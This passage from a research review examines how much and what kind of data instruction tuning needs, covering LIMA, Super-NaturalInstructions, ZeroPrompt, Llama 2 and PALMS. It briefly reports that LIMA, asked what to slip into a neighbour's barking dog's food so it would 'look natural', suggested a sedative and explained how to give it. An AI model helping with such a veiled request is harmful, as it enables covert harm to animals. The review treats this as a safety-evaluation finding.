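The plateau depends on what ROUGE-L could measure. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.998 between ROUGE-L and human ratings, but they were comparing models of very different quality. A metric can rank such models correctly and still miss a modest difference between a model tuned on 64 examples per task and one tuned on 1,000. Something similar happened later with Self-Instruct, where human ratings kept improving long after scores on this benchmark had levelled off.

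The tasks were also a narrow sample of what people ask for. Most came from academic datasets, and the team acknowledged that the tasks leaned towards short responses. In six of the 12 test categories, the model only had to choose a label or supply a very short answer. The training setup for the scaling experiments limited outputs to 128 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about essays, long explanations or conversations. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure for some tasks with longer answers. In grammar correction, for instance, a model can score highly by copying the faulty sentence.

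The experiment showed that most of a large templated collection was redundant, but it did not show how small a varied set could be. Its 48,448 examples were 48 times as many as LIMA's 1,000. Spread across the 757 tasks, 1,000 examples would give each task only one or two, far below the point where the curve flattened.

### Can tasks replace model size?

Wang and colleagues also tuned T5 models of different sizes. T5-large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks. Training on about six times as many tasks therefore made up for having about a quarter of the parameters. The team described task diversity as an alternative to a larger model, though larger models still did better at every size it tried.

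Three months earlier, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) had made a stronger claim in *ZeroPrompt*. They combined 80 public Chinese datasets with more than 1,000 from the production systems of their company, Recurrent AI. They trained models of 0.4, 1.5 and 12 billion parameters on unlabelled text and up to 800 production tasks, then tested them on held-out production tasks.

With 800 tasks, the smallest model came close to the largest, and the team estimated that the small model needed about a thirtieth of the computation to reach this level. They also varied the number of tasks while keeping the total number of examples the same, a comparison that Super-NaturalInstructions lacks. For classification tasks, the table gives the number of examples per answer category.

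| Parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples each | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples each | 800 tasks, 128 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The last two columns have the same total number of examples, and every model did better when the examples came from more tasks. This is the most direct support for the task-breadth view from 2022. But the first two columns support the volume view. Ten times as many examples per task raised the smallest model's score by 12 points, even with slightly fewer tasks. For the largest model, the extra examples added 3.9 points, while spreading the same total over ten times as many tasks added 0.7.

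These gains came at well over 64 examples, the point where Tk-Instruct stopped improving. The choice of test tasks probably explains much of the difference. ZeroPrompt's production tests included "Return Amount", "Refunding Amount" and "Promise for Refunding", and most of the training tasks were of the same few types. When training and test tasks are this similar, another training example is almost an example of the test task, so the older findings from supervised learning should apply.

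The similarity also helps to explain the disagreement about model size. Wang and colleagues wrote that their results contradicted ZeroPrompt's claim that size has "little impact" once there are enough tasks, though they may have quoted an earlier version, since ZeroPrompt's abstract now has "less impact". Both teams found that extra tasks could make up for a smaller model, but they disagreed about whether a larger model's advantage almost disappears. In ZeroPrompt's table, the advantage shrank from 14.3 points to 2.1, but scores there were nearing 90, which left little room for a larger model to do better. The advantage remained on the more varied tests of Super-NaturalInstructions.

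Xu and colleagues accepted most of this limitation. Adding production tasks still helped when they held out whole types of production task, but average performance on the public datasets did not rise steadily. They concluded that more tasks help substantially when training and test tasks are similar, but did not claim this for arbitrary tasks.

### What an extra wording is worth

Writing a new instruction for an existing task takes much less work than finding a new task. In *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the value of these extra instructions. They took 426 tasks from an early version of Super-NaturalInstructions and had graduate students reword the definitions, producing an average of 4.6 variants per task. They then compared small models trained on several wordings with those trained on one.

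Suppose a model trained on V wordings and n examples does as well as a single-wording model trained on n′ examples. The value of an extra wording is then

$$\frac{n' - n}{V}$$

If eight wordings and 400 examples matched one wording and 2,000 examples, for instance, each wording would be worth 200 examples. Puri and colleagues reported roughly that average, with estimates ranging from 58 to 460 depending on how much data they started with and whether the model trained on one task or many.

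The average is hard to apply elsewhere because the value of a wording depends heavily on the amount of data. In a test with a 220-million-parameter T5 model, training on 5% of the examples gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.98 with a single wording and 75.7 with several. Training on all the examples gave 79.4 and 83.2. At 5%, the single-wording model had barely begun to learn the task, so almost any change that got it started would have looked very valuable.

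*Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (Isonuma, Mori and Sakata, 2023) found a smaller benefit from varying the instructions automatically. The experiment used a T5 model of the same size, 100 examples per task and the 119 English test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. An optimiser learned strings of numbers to place in front of the written definitions, which made the instructions more varied. The score rose from 33.8 to 35.0.

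### Varying the instructions and nothing else

Real datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to change only their variety. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) therefore used an artificial problem in which each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Given the rule "iss → art" and the word "mississippi", the correct output is "martissippi". They trained small models from scratch on a million examples each, but varied the number of rules.

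Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change occurred abruptly at around 400 rules.

The kind of rule also mattered. When every training rule used strings with a special structure, such as repeated letters, the models scored zero on rules with less structured strings. Combining three such families of rules in training solved the problem. An uneven distribution of examples across rules hurt models trained on 1,000 rules, because most of the rules became too rare to learn from. It made little difference to models trained on 10,000 or more.

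The researchers also gave a pretrained model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a harder version of the task in which it had to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement. The model again needed many different instructions. Once it had 9,000 instructions, removing half of the examples evenly across them did not hurt its performance.

This is strong evidence that a model can fail to generalise for lack of variety, no matter how many examples it gets. But the threshold of several hundred rules can't be applied to real datasets, because by most definitions all the rules belong to one task, replacing text, and most of the models had no pretraining. A pretrained base model already has many of the skills it needs to do what people ask.

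Zhang, Wang and Charton's *Only-IF* (2024) extended the work to ordinary training data. The team tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems. They then replaced some of these examples with data from Alpaca or OpenOrca, another broad instruction dataset. The scores below are benchmark averages with and without IFEval, a test of instruction following.

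| Training data | Examples | All benchmarks | IFEval | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract | 20,000 | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| UltraInteract | 80,000 | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| Half UltraInteract, half Alpaca | 20,000 | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| Three-quarters UltraInteract, one-quarter OpenOrca | 40,000 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 51.6 |

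Both mixtures of 20,000 examples, one with OpenOrca and one with Alpaca, beat 80,000 examples of UltraInteract on the overall average, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quantity. Most of the advantage came from IFEval. On the other benchmarks, quadrupling the UltraInteract data raised the average by more than 4 points, and the Alpaca mixture did about as well as the 80,000 examples while the OpenOrca mixture did worse. Still, matching the larger set with a quarter of the data is a good result for variety. The datasets also differ in who or what wrote their responses and how, so some of the effect may come from the responses rather than the range of requests.

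Too much variety can hurt a specialised model. In a related experiment, a coding model tuned on 20,000 coding examples scored 64.2. Replacing 2,000 of them with Alpaca data raised the score to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 the model reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 gave only 64.5. Differences of this size could be partly chance, but the team saw a similar peak with a second coding model and with artificial algebra problems.

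### Later tests

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a single 70-billion-parameter model rewrite all the responses to control for differences between them. They selected sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 requests from a pool of 117,000, with each set covering either a narrow or a wide range of topics. They tuned Llama 2 on each set, and a judging model compared each tuned model's responses with those of a model tuned on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 meant equal quality.

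Going from the narrowest to the widest range of topics improved the score by only about 1.5 to 2.4 points, while selecting for more varied vocabulary in the responses improved it by about 5 to 10. Larger sets also generally did better in this preference evaluation, even beyond 10,000 examples. However, as in the BELLE study, the judging model had also written the training responses, which could inflate the effects of both vocabulary and size.

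Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about variety, and they measured different kinds of it. *DIVE* (2026) trained models to use software tools. Increasing the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples, while keeping the same tools and kind of task, mainly helped on familiar work. Training on a wider range of tools and tasks brought larger gains on unfamiliar tests.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers started with 64,000 solutions each time, either 128 for each of 500 problems or 4 for each of 16,000, and kept only the correct ones. Average results across four base models and five mathematics benchmarks were almost identical. Since all the problems were mathematical, the extra 15,500 added no new kind of task.

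## The case for a small curated set

Scores in the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments levelled off at about 48,000 examples. In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues from Meta and three universities tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its responses to those of a model tuned on 52,000 examples, and occasionally to GPT-4's.

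The LIMA result became the main support for the curated-set view, the belief that a small set of diverse, well-written examples is enough to instruction-tune a strong base model. LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where "alignment" refers only to an assistant's manner.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues wanted to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and skills come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of its learned formats to use with people. A base model has trained on forum arguments, advertisements, exam papers and explanations, and it can continue a text in any of those styles. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-3 could already explain the moon landing to a six-year-old when it answered that request with a list of similar ones, and it only had to learn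 that the user wanted an explanation.

The team inferred from this that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. Every response in a consistent set displays the same style, so the thousandth teaches the model little more about it. But a response about photosynthesis doesn't teach a model facts about tenancy law, so a developer who had to teach both subjects would need examples of both.

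The corollary also suggests collecting responses in a single style, so that the model picks it up quickly, and varied prompts, so that the model uses that style whatever the request. Zhou and colleagues contrasted this approach with recent machine-written datasets, which in their view put quantity ahead of quality.

### The thousand examples

Three-quarters of the examples came from websites where people answer each other's questions or write for each other. The lengths below are averages in tokens, and the last column is calculated from them.

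| Source | Examples | Prompt length | Response length | Share of all response text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit stories and poems | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the team | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

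Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The team discarded five of its 179 communities as too niche and divided the others into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else. Sampling in proportion to size would have favoured a few huge communities, above all the one for programmers. The team therefore sampled with a temperature τ of 3. In the usual form of this technique, the probability of drawing from community c, which has n_c questions, is

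$$p_c = \frac{n_c^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

With τ = 3, a community with a thousand times as many questions as another supplies only ten times as many examples.

Within each community, the team took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from their titles alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. Automatic filters then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The filters also removed links and images but kept code blocks and lists.

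The wikiHow examples needed less work because moderators had already checked the articles. To keep the subjects varied, the team drew a category first and then an article within it. The title became the prompt ("How to cook an omelette?") and the article became the response. Reddit was harder to use because its users often vote for jokes over useful answers. The team picked 150 stories and poems by hand from a forum where people respond to fictional premises.

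Members of the team wrote another 200 prompts and responses in a uniform tone. Many of the responses acknowledge the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model. The last 50 examples were lightly edited from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 text-generation tasks.

LIMA's training set isn't small when measured in tokens. It contains about 750,000, of which roughly 685,000 are in the responses. The InstructGPT demonstrations had about 13 times as many examples but only around 620,000 response tokens. More than half of LIMA's response text came from wikiHow, so how-to articles dominated the training if every response token had equal weight in the loss, as in the usual formula.

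### Fifteen epochs and a choice by hand

Zhou and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA base model for 15 epochs in batches of 32 examples, using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Instead of using the final model, they compared copies saved between the 5th and 10th epochs on 50 development prompts and chose one by hand. The chosen model had been trained on each example five to ten times, over roughly 160 to 310 updates.

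LIMA selected its training checkpoints by hand because perplexity, the usual automatic measure, was misleading. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a low value on held-out text normally indicates a good model. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose as training continued, but so did the grades that ChatGPT gave its responses. InstructGPT had behaved similarly. A model's answers can apparently improve even as it becomes worse at predicting one particular writer's words.

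The development prompts influenced the training data too. An early version of LIMA often failed when a request specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The team added six examples with such constraints, and the responses to a few test questions improved greatly. The improved model could write a marketing plan with five required sections, although no training example contained one. The final set was therefore partly the result of trial and error, and a different thousand examples of similar quality, written without that feedback, might have done worse.

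### What the raters preferred

The main test used 300 new prompts, 230 written by the team and 70 from another Reddit forum. Each model gave one response to each prompt. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's response with another model's and decided whether either was significantly better.

Four of the five comparison models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4 and DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The team made the fifth by tuning the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

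Zhou and colleagues reported in their abstract that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to Bard's in 58%, and to DaVinci003's in 65%. The paper separates wins from ties only in a chart, but a critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists the percentages of wins and losses; the remainder are ties.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Neither significantly better | Opponent preferred | LIMA equal or preferred |
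|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

LIMA's responses were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, but more than half of those were ties. Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equal or preferred in 82% of cases. LIMA clearly beat Alpaca and clearly lost to Claude and GPT-4. The nine-point gaps with DaVinci003 and Bard are too small to settle which model was better, because with 300 prompts the margin of error on the gap between wins and losses is about ten percentage points.

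The post's author also estimated what would have happened if the raters had been forced to choose. The estimate assumes that the difference in quality a rater perceives follows a normal distribution, and that the rater declares a tie when the difference is close to zero. If w is LIMA's share of wins and l its share of losses, then

$$\text{LIMA's share without ties} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w) + \Phi^{-1}(1-l)}{2}\right)$$

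where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4, w is 0.18 and l is 0.57, which gives LIMA 29%. The same calculation gives 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca.

Press reports often presented the combined figures as outright wins. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that raters preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time; the true figure was 18%. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's Breakthrough Language Model on Par with GPT-4 and Bard in Performance* described the GPT-4 result correctly but gave the 58% and 65% as outright preferences. It also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, considered LIMA on par with GPT-4 and Bard in performance. The figures are easy to misread because the abstract uses the word "equivalent" only beside the GPT-4 figure.

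Alpaca is the most useful comparison for judging how much data a developer needs, because it had the same base model as LIMA. LIMA won about twice as often as it lost, with 1,000 examples to Alpaca's 52,000. But the datasets also differed in who wrote them. DaVinci003 wrote Alpaca's training responses, and raters liked LIMA's outputs at least as much as DaVinci003's own. A model that learns to imitate DaVinci003 will probably not do much better than DaVinci003, however many examples it trains on. The comparison is therefore good evidence that 1,000 good responses can produce a better model than 52,000 mediocre ones, but it doesn't show that 52,000 good responses would be no better than 1,000.

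The ratings seem fairly reliable. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, two annotators received one point when they agreed, half a point when exactly one of them declared a tie, and nothing otherwise. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82%, while random labels would score about 56%. A crowd worker paired with GPT-4 scored 78%, and repeating the study with GPT-4 as the judge produced much the same pattern. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's responses to its own 19% of the time.

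Members of the team also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them to anything, and judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. A model can evidently become a useful assistant with very few training examples, even if it doesn't match the best products.

### Separating variety, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples had worked, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets. Each tuned model generated five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples because training the smaller model on 1,000 was possible but less stable.

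In the test of variety, a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples did significantly better than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples. Both sources had good responses, but every wikiHow prompt was a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. A wikiHow article, for instance, is more than three times as long as a Stack Exchange answer and has a different style.

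To test the effect of quality, the team compared the filtered Stack Exchange data with an unfiltered sample from the same sites. The filtered data raised the average grade by 0.5 points, but the filters selected for length and style as well as quality. They removed all answers under 1,200 characters, so they may have helped simply by teaching the model to write longer answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, later found that training on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in standard datasets could beat training on LIMA's carefully selected examples when language models judged the results.

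The experiment on quantity produced the most quoted result. The team drew larger and larger training sets from the filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the size of the smallest, and the grades did not improve. If the smallest set had 2,000 examples, as in the other two experiments, the largest had 32,000. With the same number of epochs, the model also trained longer on the larger sets, so too little training is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

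However, all of the added examples came from Stack Exchange, which covers topics from cooking to physics to English grammar but consists almost entirely of questions followed by explanations. Another 30,000 examples would add many topics but very few emails, stories or summaries. The experiment therefore hardly tested volume with varied data, where the case for it is strongest. Zhou and colleagues were careful to report diminishing returns from quantity "without also scaling up prompt diversity".

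The grader may also have contributed to the plateau. The team told ChatGPT to give the top grade only to responses that used devices such as headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make them easy to read. The instructions did not mention factual accuracy at any grade. Once a model had learned the right layout and level of detail, ChatGPT would have had trouble detecting further improvement in the content. ChatGPT's scores did rise with more data in the BELLE study, but that data was more varied and ChatGPT had written the responses in it.

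LIMA ran its quantity experiment only on the 7-billion-parameter model. It never tuned the 65-billion-parameter model on 5,000 or 10,000 examples chosen with the same care, so it doesn't show how much better a larger curated set might have been.

### Thirty dialogues and thirteen refusals

Every conversation in LIMA's original training set had only one exchange. In ten live conversations, the model often referred sensibly to earlier turns, but it failed to follow the prompt in 15 of 42 turns. In six of the ten conversations, it failed within the first three exchanges.

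The team then collected 30 dialogues, writing ten and adapting the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They tuned LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples and repeated the conversations from the same starting prompts. This time the model failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. The team judged the new model's conversation significantly better in seven cases and equal in three.

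Zhou and colleagues took this as further support for their hypothesis, reasoning that 30 examples could hardly teach a model to converse unless pretraining had already prepared it. The result also fits the task-breadth view, since adding 3% more examples of a missing kind brought a large improvement, while adding up to 15 times more of the same kind had brought none. The tests differed in model size and grading method, so the two effects aren't directly comparable.

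The dialogues also show a weakness in the original set. A thousand well-chosen examples were not enough for conversation, and the first attempt was not enough for requests about structure. Once the team noticed each gap, a few examples were enough to fix it. But the public asks an assistant for many different things, so a developer could need many such fixes, even if each is small.

LIMA's training set also contained little safety data. Thirteen prompts were harmful or offensive in some way, and the team wrote full or partial refusals that explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when that intent was implicit. When one user described a barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural", LIMA suggested a sedating medicine and explained how to give it.

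With only 30 prompts, the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The forum post points out that the team did not try the same prompts on the other models, so nobody can tell whether 80% was good for the time. It also says that a team that tests its model mainly on prompts it wrote itself may learn only how good the team is at finding failures.

A commenter on the post pointed out that saying 99.7% of a model's responses are good is very different from being 99.7% confident that it will behave safely whatever anyone asks. This distinction matters for the wider sense of alignment. LIMA's result is a modest measurement of how often a model's responses are good.

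### How far the evidence supports the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues wrote that their model's ability to compete with leading models after so little tuning "strongly supports" the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that a small set should be enough, so finding that one was enough for many prompts makes the hypothesis more likely. But other explanations imply the same outcome.

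A large pretrained model may simply learn quickly. If tuning taught LIMA a new skill, such as organising a long answer around a plan, a capable base model might have picked it up from a few hundred demonstrations, and the raters' preferences would have looked the same. To tell whether tuning taught a skill or drew out an existing one, an experimenter has to test what the base model could already do, perhaps by putting solved examples in its prompt. The study did not include such a test, because all five models it compared with LIMA had already been tuned. The dialogue experiment leaves the same question open, because the model may already have been able to converse or may have learned part of that ability from the 30 dialogues.

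Zhou and colleagues also stated the hypothesis without defining "knowledge" or "capabilities", or saying how good a model must be to count as sufficiently tuned. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that this vagueness let supporters offer quite different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis and gave critics undefined terms to attack.

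Another problem is that the test resembled the training data. Separate groups of team members wrote the training and test prompts to keep the two apart, but the paper reports in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand and that shared assumptions are visible in the data. Of the 50 prompts whose responses the team graded, 43 had a training example in a related format. Alpaca had no comparable advantage because most of its training requests came from a language model.

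The similarity between its training and test prompts probably helped LIMA, but it is unlikely to account for all of its success. On 20 prompts without a related training example, the team judged 9 responses excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. The 20% failure rate was higher than the 12% in the main sample, though both samples are too small for a firm comparison. *LIMIT* (2023) describes the LIMA test prompts as "in domain" with the training data by design, but it also reports that GPT-4 preferred LIMA-tuned models on prompts from a different instruction dataset.

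The forum critic's main complaint was that the paper contained no benchmark evaluations. LIMA's raters judged which response they preferred, so the study could not show whether the model knew more or less than its rivals, or whether its code worked. Some commenters found the complaint unfair. One argued that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, which may have leaked into training data or contain badly designed questions. Another pointed out that general-knowledge tests such as MMLU measure capabilities that alignment training rarely improves.

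Both replies are partly convincing, but the second also shows why a benchmark would have been useful. The hypothesis concerns where knowledge and skills come from, so if it is right, LIMA should score about as well as a model tuned from the same base on far more data. A few benchmarks could have tested this with little effort. A preference evaluation is a weak substitute, because people and judging models can prefer a wrong response. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a LIMA-tuned model won more comparisons on school mathematics problems than a model tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples, even though many of the LIMA-tuned model's answers were incorrect.

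Other parts of the critique are weaker. Its author claims that RLHF is meant to make models safe and consistent, not to make their responses more popular, so beating DaVinci003 on preferences proves little. But InstructGPT's developers used human rankings to make the model more helpful as well as less harmful. The author also argues that a small set of good examples can't rule out bad behaviour, since a deceptive writer could have produced the same examples. One commenter replied that the hypothesis includes no guarantee of ruling anything out.

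Zhou and colleagues stated two limits. First, writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up, so the "less" in the paper's title refers to the number of examples, not the amount of work. Second, LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response. The main study could not measure this well, since it used one response per prompt and few of the prompts were hostile.

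### Llama 2 and the move to comparisons

*Llama 2*, released by Meta in July 2023, reports that the company started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets but found many of them lacking in variety and quality, particularly for conversation. Meta then collected several thousand better examples from paid annotators. It got notably better results when it set aside millions of examples from other sources and used the smaller set. Under the heading "Quality Is All You Need", the paper describes this as similar in spirit to LIMA's findings.

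Llama 2's developers stopped after collecting 27,540 examples, having found that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. This was about 27 times as many as LIMA used, but a tiny fraction of the millions they had set aside. The decision is significant because they had the money to continue and a product to release. But it is limited evidence about quantity, because the smaller set differed from the public data in both source and quality, and the report doesn't show how performance changed with the number of examples.

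The developers also stopped collecting written responses because the tuned model's were often just as good as the annotators', which they found by comparing the two on 180 examples. Paying people to write more would then have gained little. The annotators could still judge which of two responses was better, so the developers moved more of the effort to collecting comparisons for RLHF.

Meta's product team collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written example. Public datasets brought the total available for training the reward models to 2.9 million. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning matters much less than pretraining, but Meta's team put far more annotation into feedback than into demonstrations. The reward models grew more accurate with each new batch of comparisons, with no plateau, and the team expected further annotation to improve them.

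## Whether the field held the volume view before 2023

Before 2023, researchers published very large instruction-tuning datasets but rarely attributed their usefulness to their size. Over the same period, several projects at companies building assistants tuned or prompted models with between 14 and about 13,000 written demonstrations. In many accounts, however, LIMA ended a period when researchers believed that instruction tuning needed as many examples as possible.

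### How researchers described the past in 2023

In LIMA's introduction, Zhou and colleagues write that earlier work focused on instruction tuning over "large multi-million-example datasets" and, more recently, on RLHF with feedback from "millions of interactions with human annotators". They cite three works for the multi-million-example datasets. Only one of these is from before 2023, the paper on the models Google trained on its second Flan mixture.

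LIMA cites InstructGPT as one of two sources for its claim of millions of interactions with human annotators, but InstructGPT's figures are lower. Even if its raters had ranked nine responses, the maximum, for each of the 33,000 comparison prompts, they would have read only about 300,000 responses, which form about 1.2 million pairs.

*LIMIT*, from November 2023, makes the stronger claim that the consensus "ricocheted" within a year from "finetune on as much data as possible" to tuning only on a small, high-quality dataset. It puts the first slogan in quotation marks, but the example it gives is a dataset, the second Flan mixture, which has 15 million examples. It also describes a "more is better" approach, again citing large collections and the benchmark scores they improved. In both cases it infers what people believed from what they built. The same introduction complains of a "lack of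 consensus" about fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a consensus had reversed.

The two papers even disagree about how to classify Alpaca, which was trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues list it among the projects that put quantity ahead of quality, while *LIMIT* groups it with LIMA as a study claiming that a small amount of good data is enough. Alpaca's dataset was much smaller than Flan's but much larger than LIMA's, and there was no agreed size separating the two sides of the supposed reversal.

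These recollections are still some evidence, because the researchers worked in the field and would have heard opinions that never reached a paper. *LIMIT* also mentions "some initial scepticism" that fewer than 1,000 examples could be enough. But both papers benefited from a sharp contrast. LIMA's result looks more impressive next to datasets of millions of examples, and *LIMIT* set out to reconcile two extremes.

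### Eighty answers from a professional writer

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI used 80 examples to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive topics. They chose eight categories of topic and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On human characteristics, for instance, they wanted it to treat beauty as subjective. Seventy of the training questions covered broad subjects ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"), and ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long.

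Solaiman and Dennison chose the number of examples by experiment. They tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on increasing numbers of their own question-and-answer pairs, and checked its punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were the right length. Most of these measures levelled off at around 60 examples. They found this two years before LIMA, although the measures mainly concerned the form of the answers.

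Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, found that the values-targeted model matched the intended positions significantly better than the base model in every category. The effect increased with model size. Some gains were modest, such as a rise from 3.26 to 3.47 out of 5 on terrorism. The values-targeted model scored within one percentage point of the base model on most capability benchmarks. A control model tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia produced less toxic text than the base model but more than the values-targeted model, so well-edited prose alone may account for part of the reduction in toxicity.

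Much of the curated-set view already appears in the paper. One of the researchers wrote the answers for a first version herself, and the model's output was as weak as her samples. The team then hired the writer and remarked that it "seems obvious in retrospect" that a model will match the quality of its training examples. They wondered whether tuning on so few examples might be equivalent to putting them all in the prompt, which is close to the idea that tuning only draws out what a model can already do.

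Solaiman and Dennison wrote that they had needed "surprisingly few samples", so they or their readers presumably expected to need more. However, they compare this with the data needed to train a whole language model, and they don't mention larger instruction datasets. PALMS was also much narrower than LIMA. All its prompts were questions, and every test question targeted one of the eight categories.

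*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), in which other researchers studied the values in GPT-3's output, cites PALMS and describes smaller, more targeted fine-tuning datasets as a promising option. It warns that the process takes a lot of labour, time and money.

### Fourteen conversations in a prompt

Anthropic built an early assistant with even less written material. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. The assistant in each conversation was polite, helpful and accurate. Two members of the team wrote the conversations informally and did not try to optimise them for any test.

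A long prompt takes up space and computing time with every request, so the team tried to train its effect into the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would have had a different effect. If a model's prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the same list makes the model more likely to produce such lists, but doesn't lead it to begin a new text with 64.

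The team's solution, called context distillation, was to train a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right)$$

where C is the set of conversations, X is text from a large corpus such as the pretraining data, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the copy. The divergence D_KL is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Nobody has to write more conversations, because the extra training text can be ordinary writing.

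Contractors chose the model with the full prompt over the distilled copy about 53% of the time. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to work less well than one with all 14. The full prompt also improved the larger models' scores on a harmlessness test, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

Askell and colleagues called prompting a baseline and did not expect it to produce a fully aligned model. Their human comparison did not include a model tuned on thousands of demonstrations, so it can't show how far prompting fell short of such tuning. But the work shows that in 2021 a leading laboratory considered a handful of conversations a reasonable starting point for a general assistant.

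The same team did worry about the quantity of human feedback. It expected small datasets to limit the performance of preference models, its name for reward models, and noted that good human data could be expensive. It therefore trained these models first on large public datasets, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and found that they then needed fewer human comparisons.

### What OpenAI paid for

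*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The model browsed by issuing text commands, such as running a search or quoting a passage. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing the same task and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. In 92% of the demonstrations, the question came from a single Reddit forum, so the tasks varied little. Each demonstration was a sequence of commands, and the model received a new prompt before each one. If each prompt and its command count as one example, the dataset had far more than 6,000 examples.

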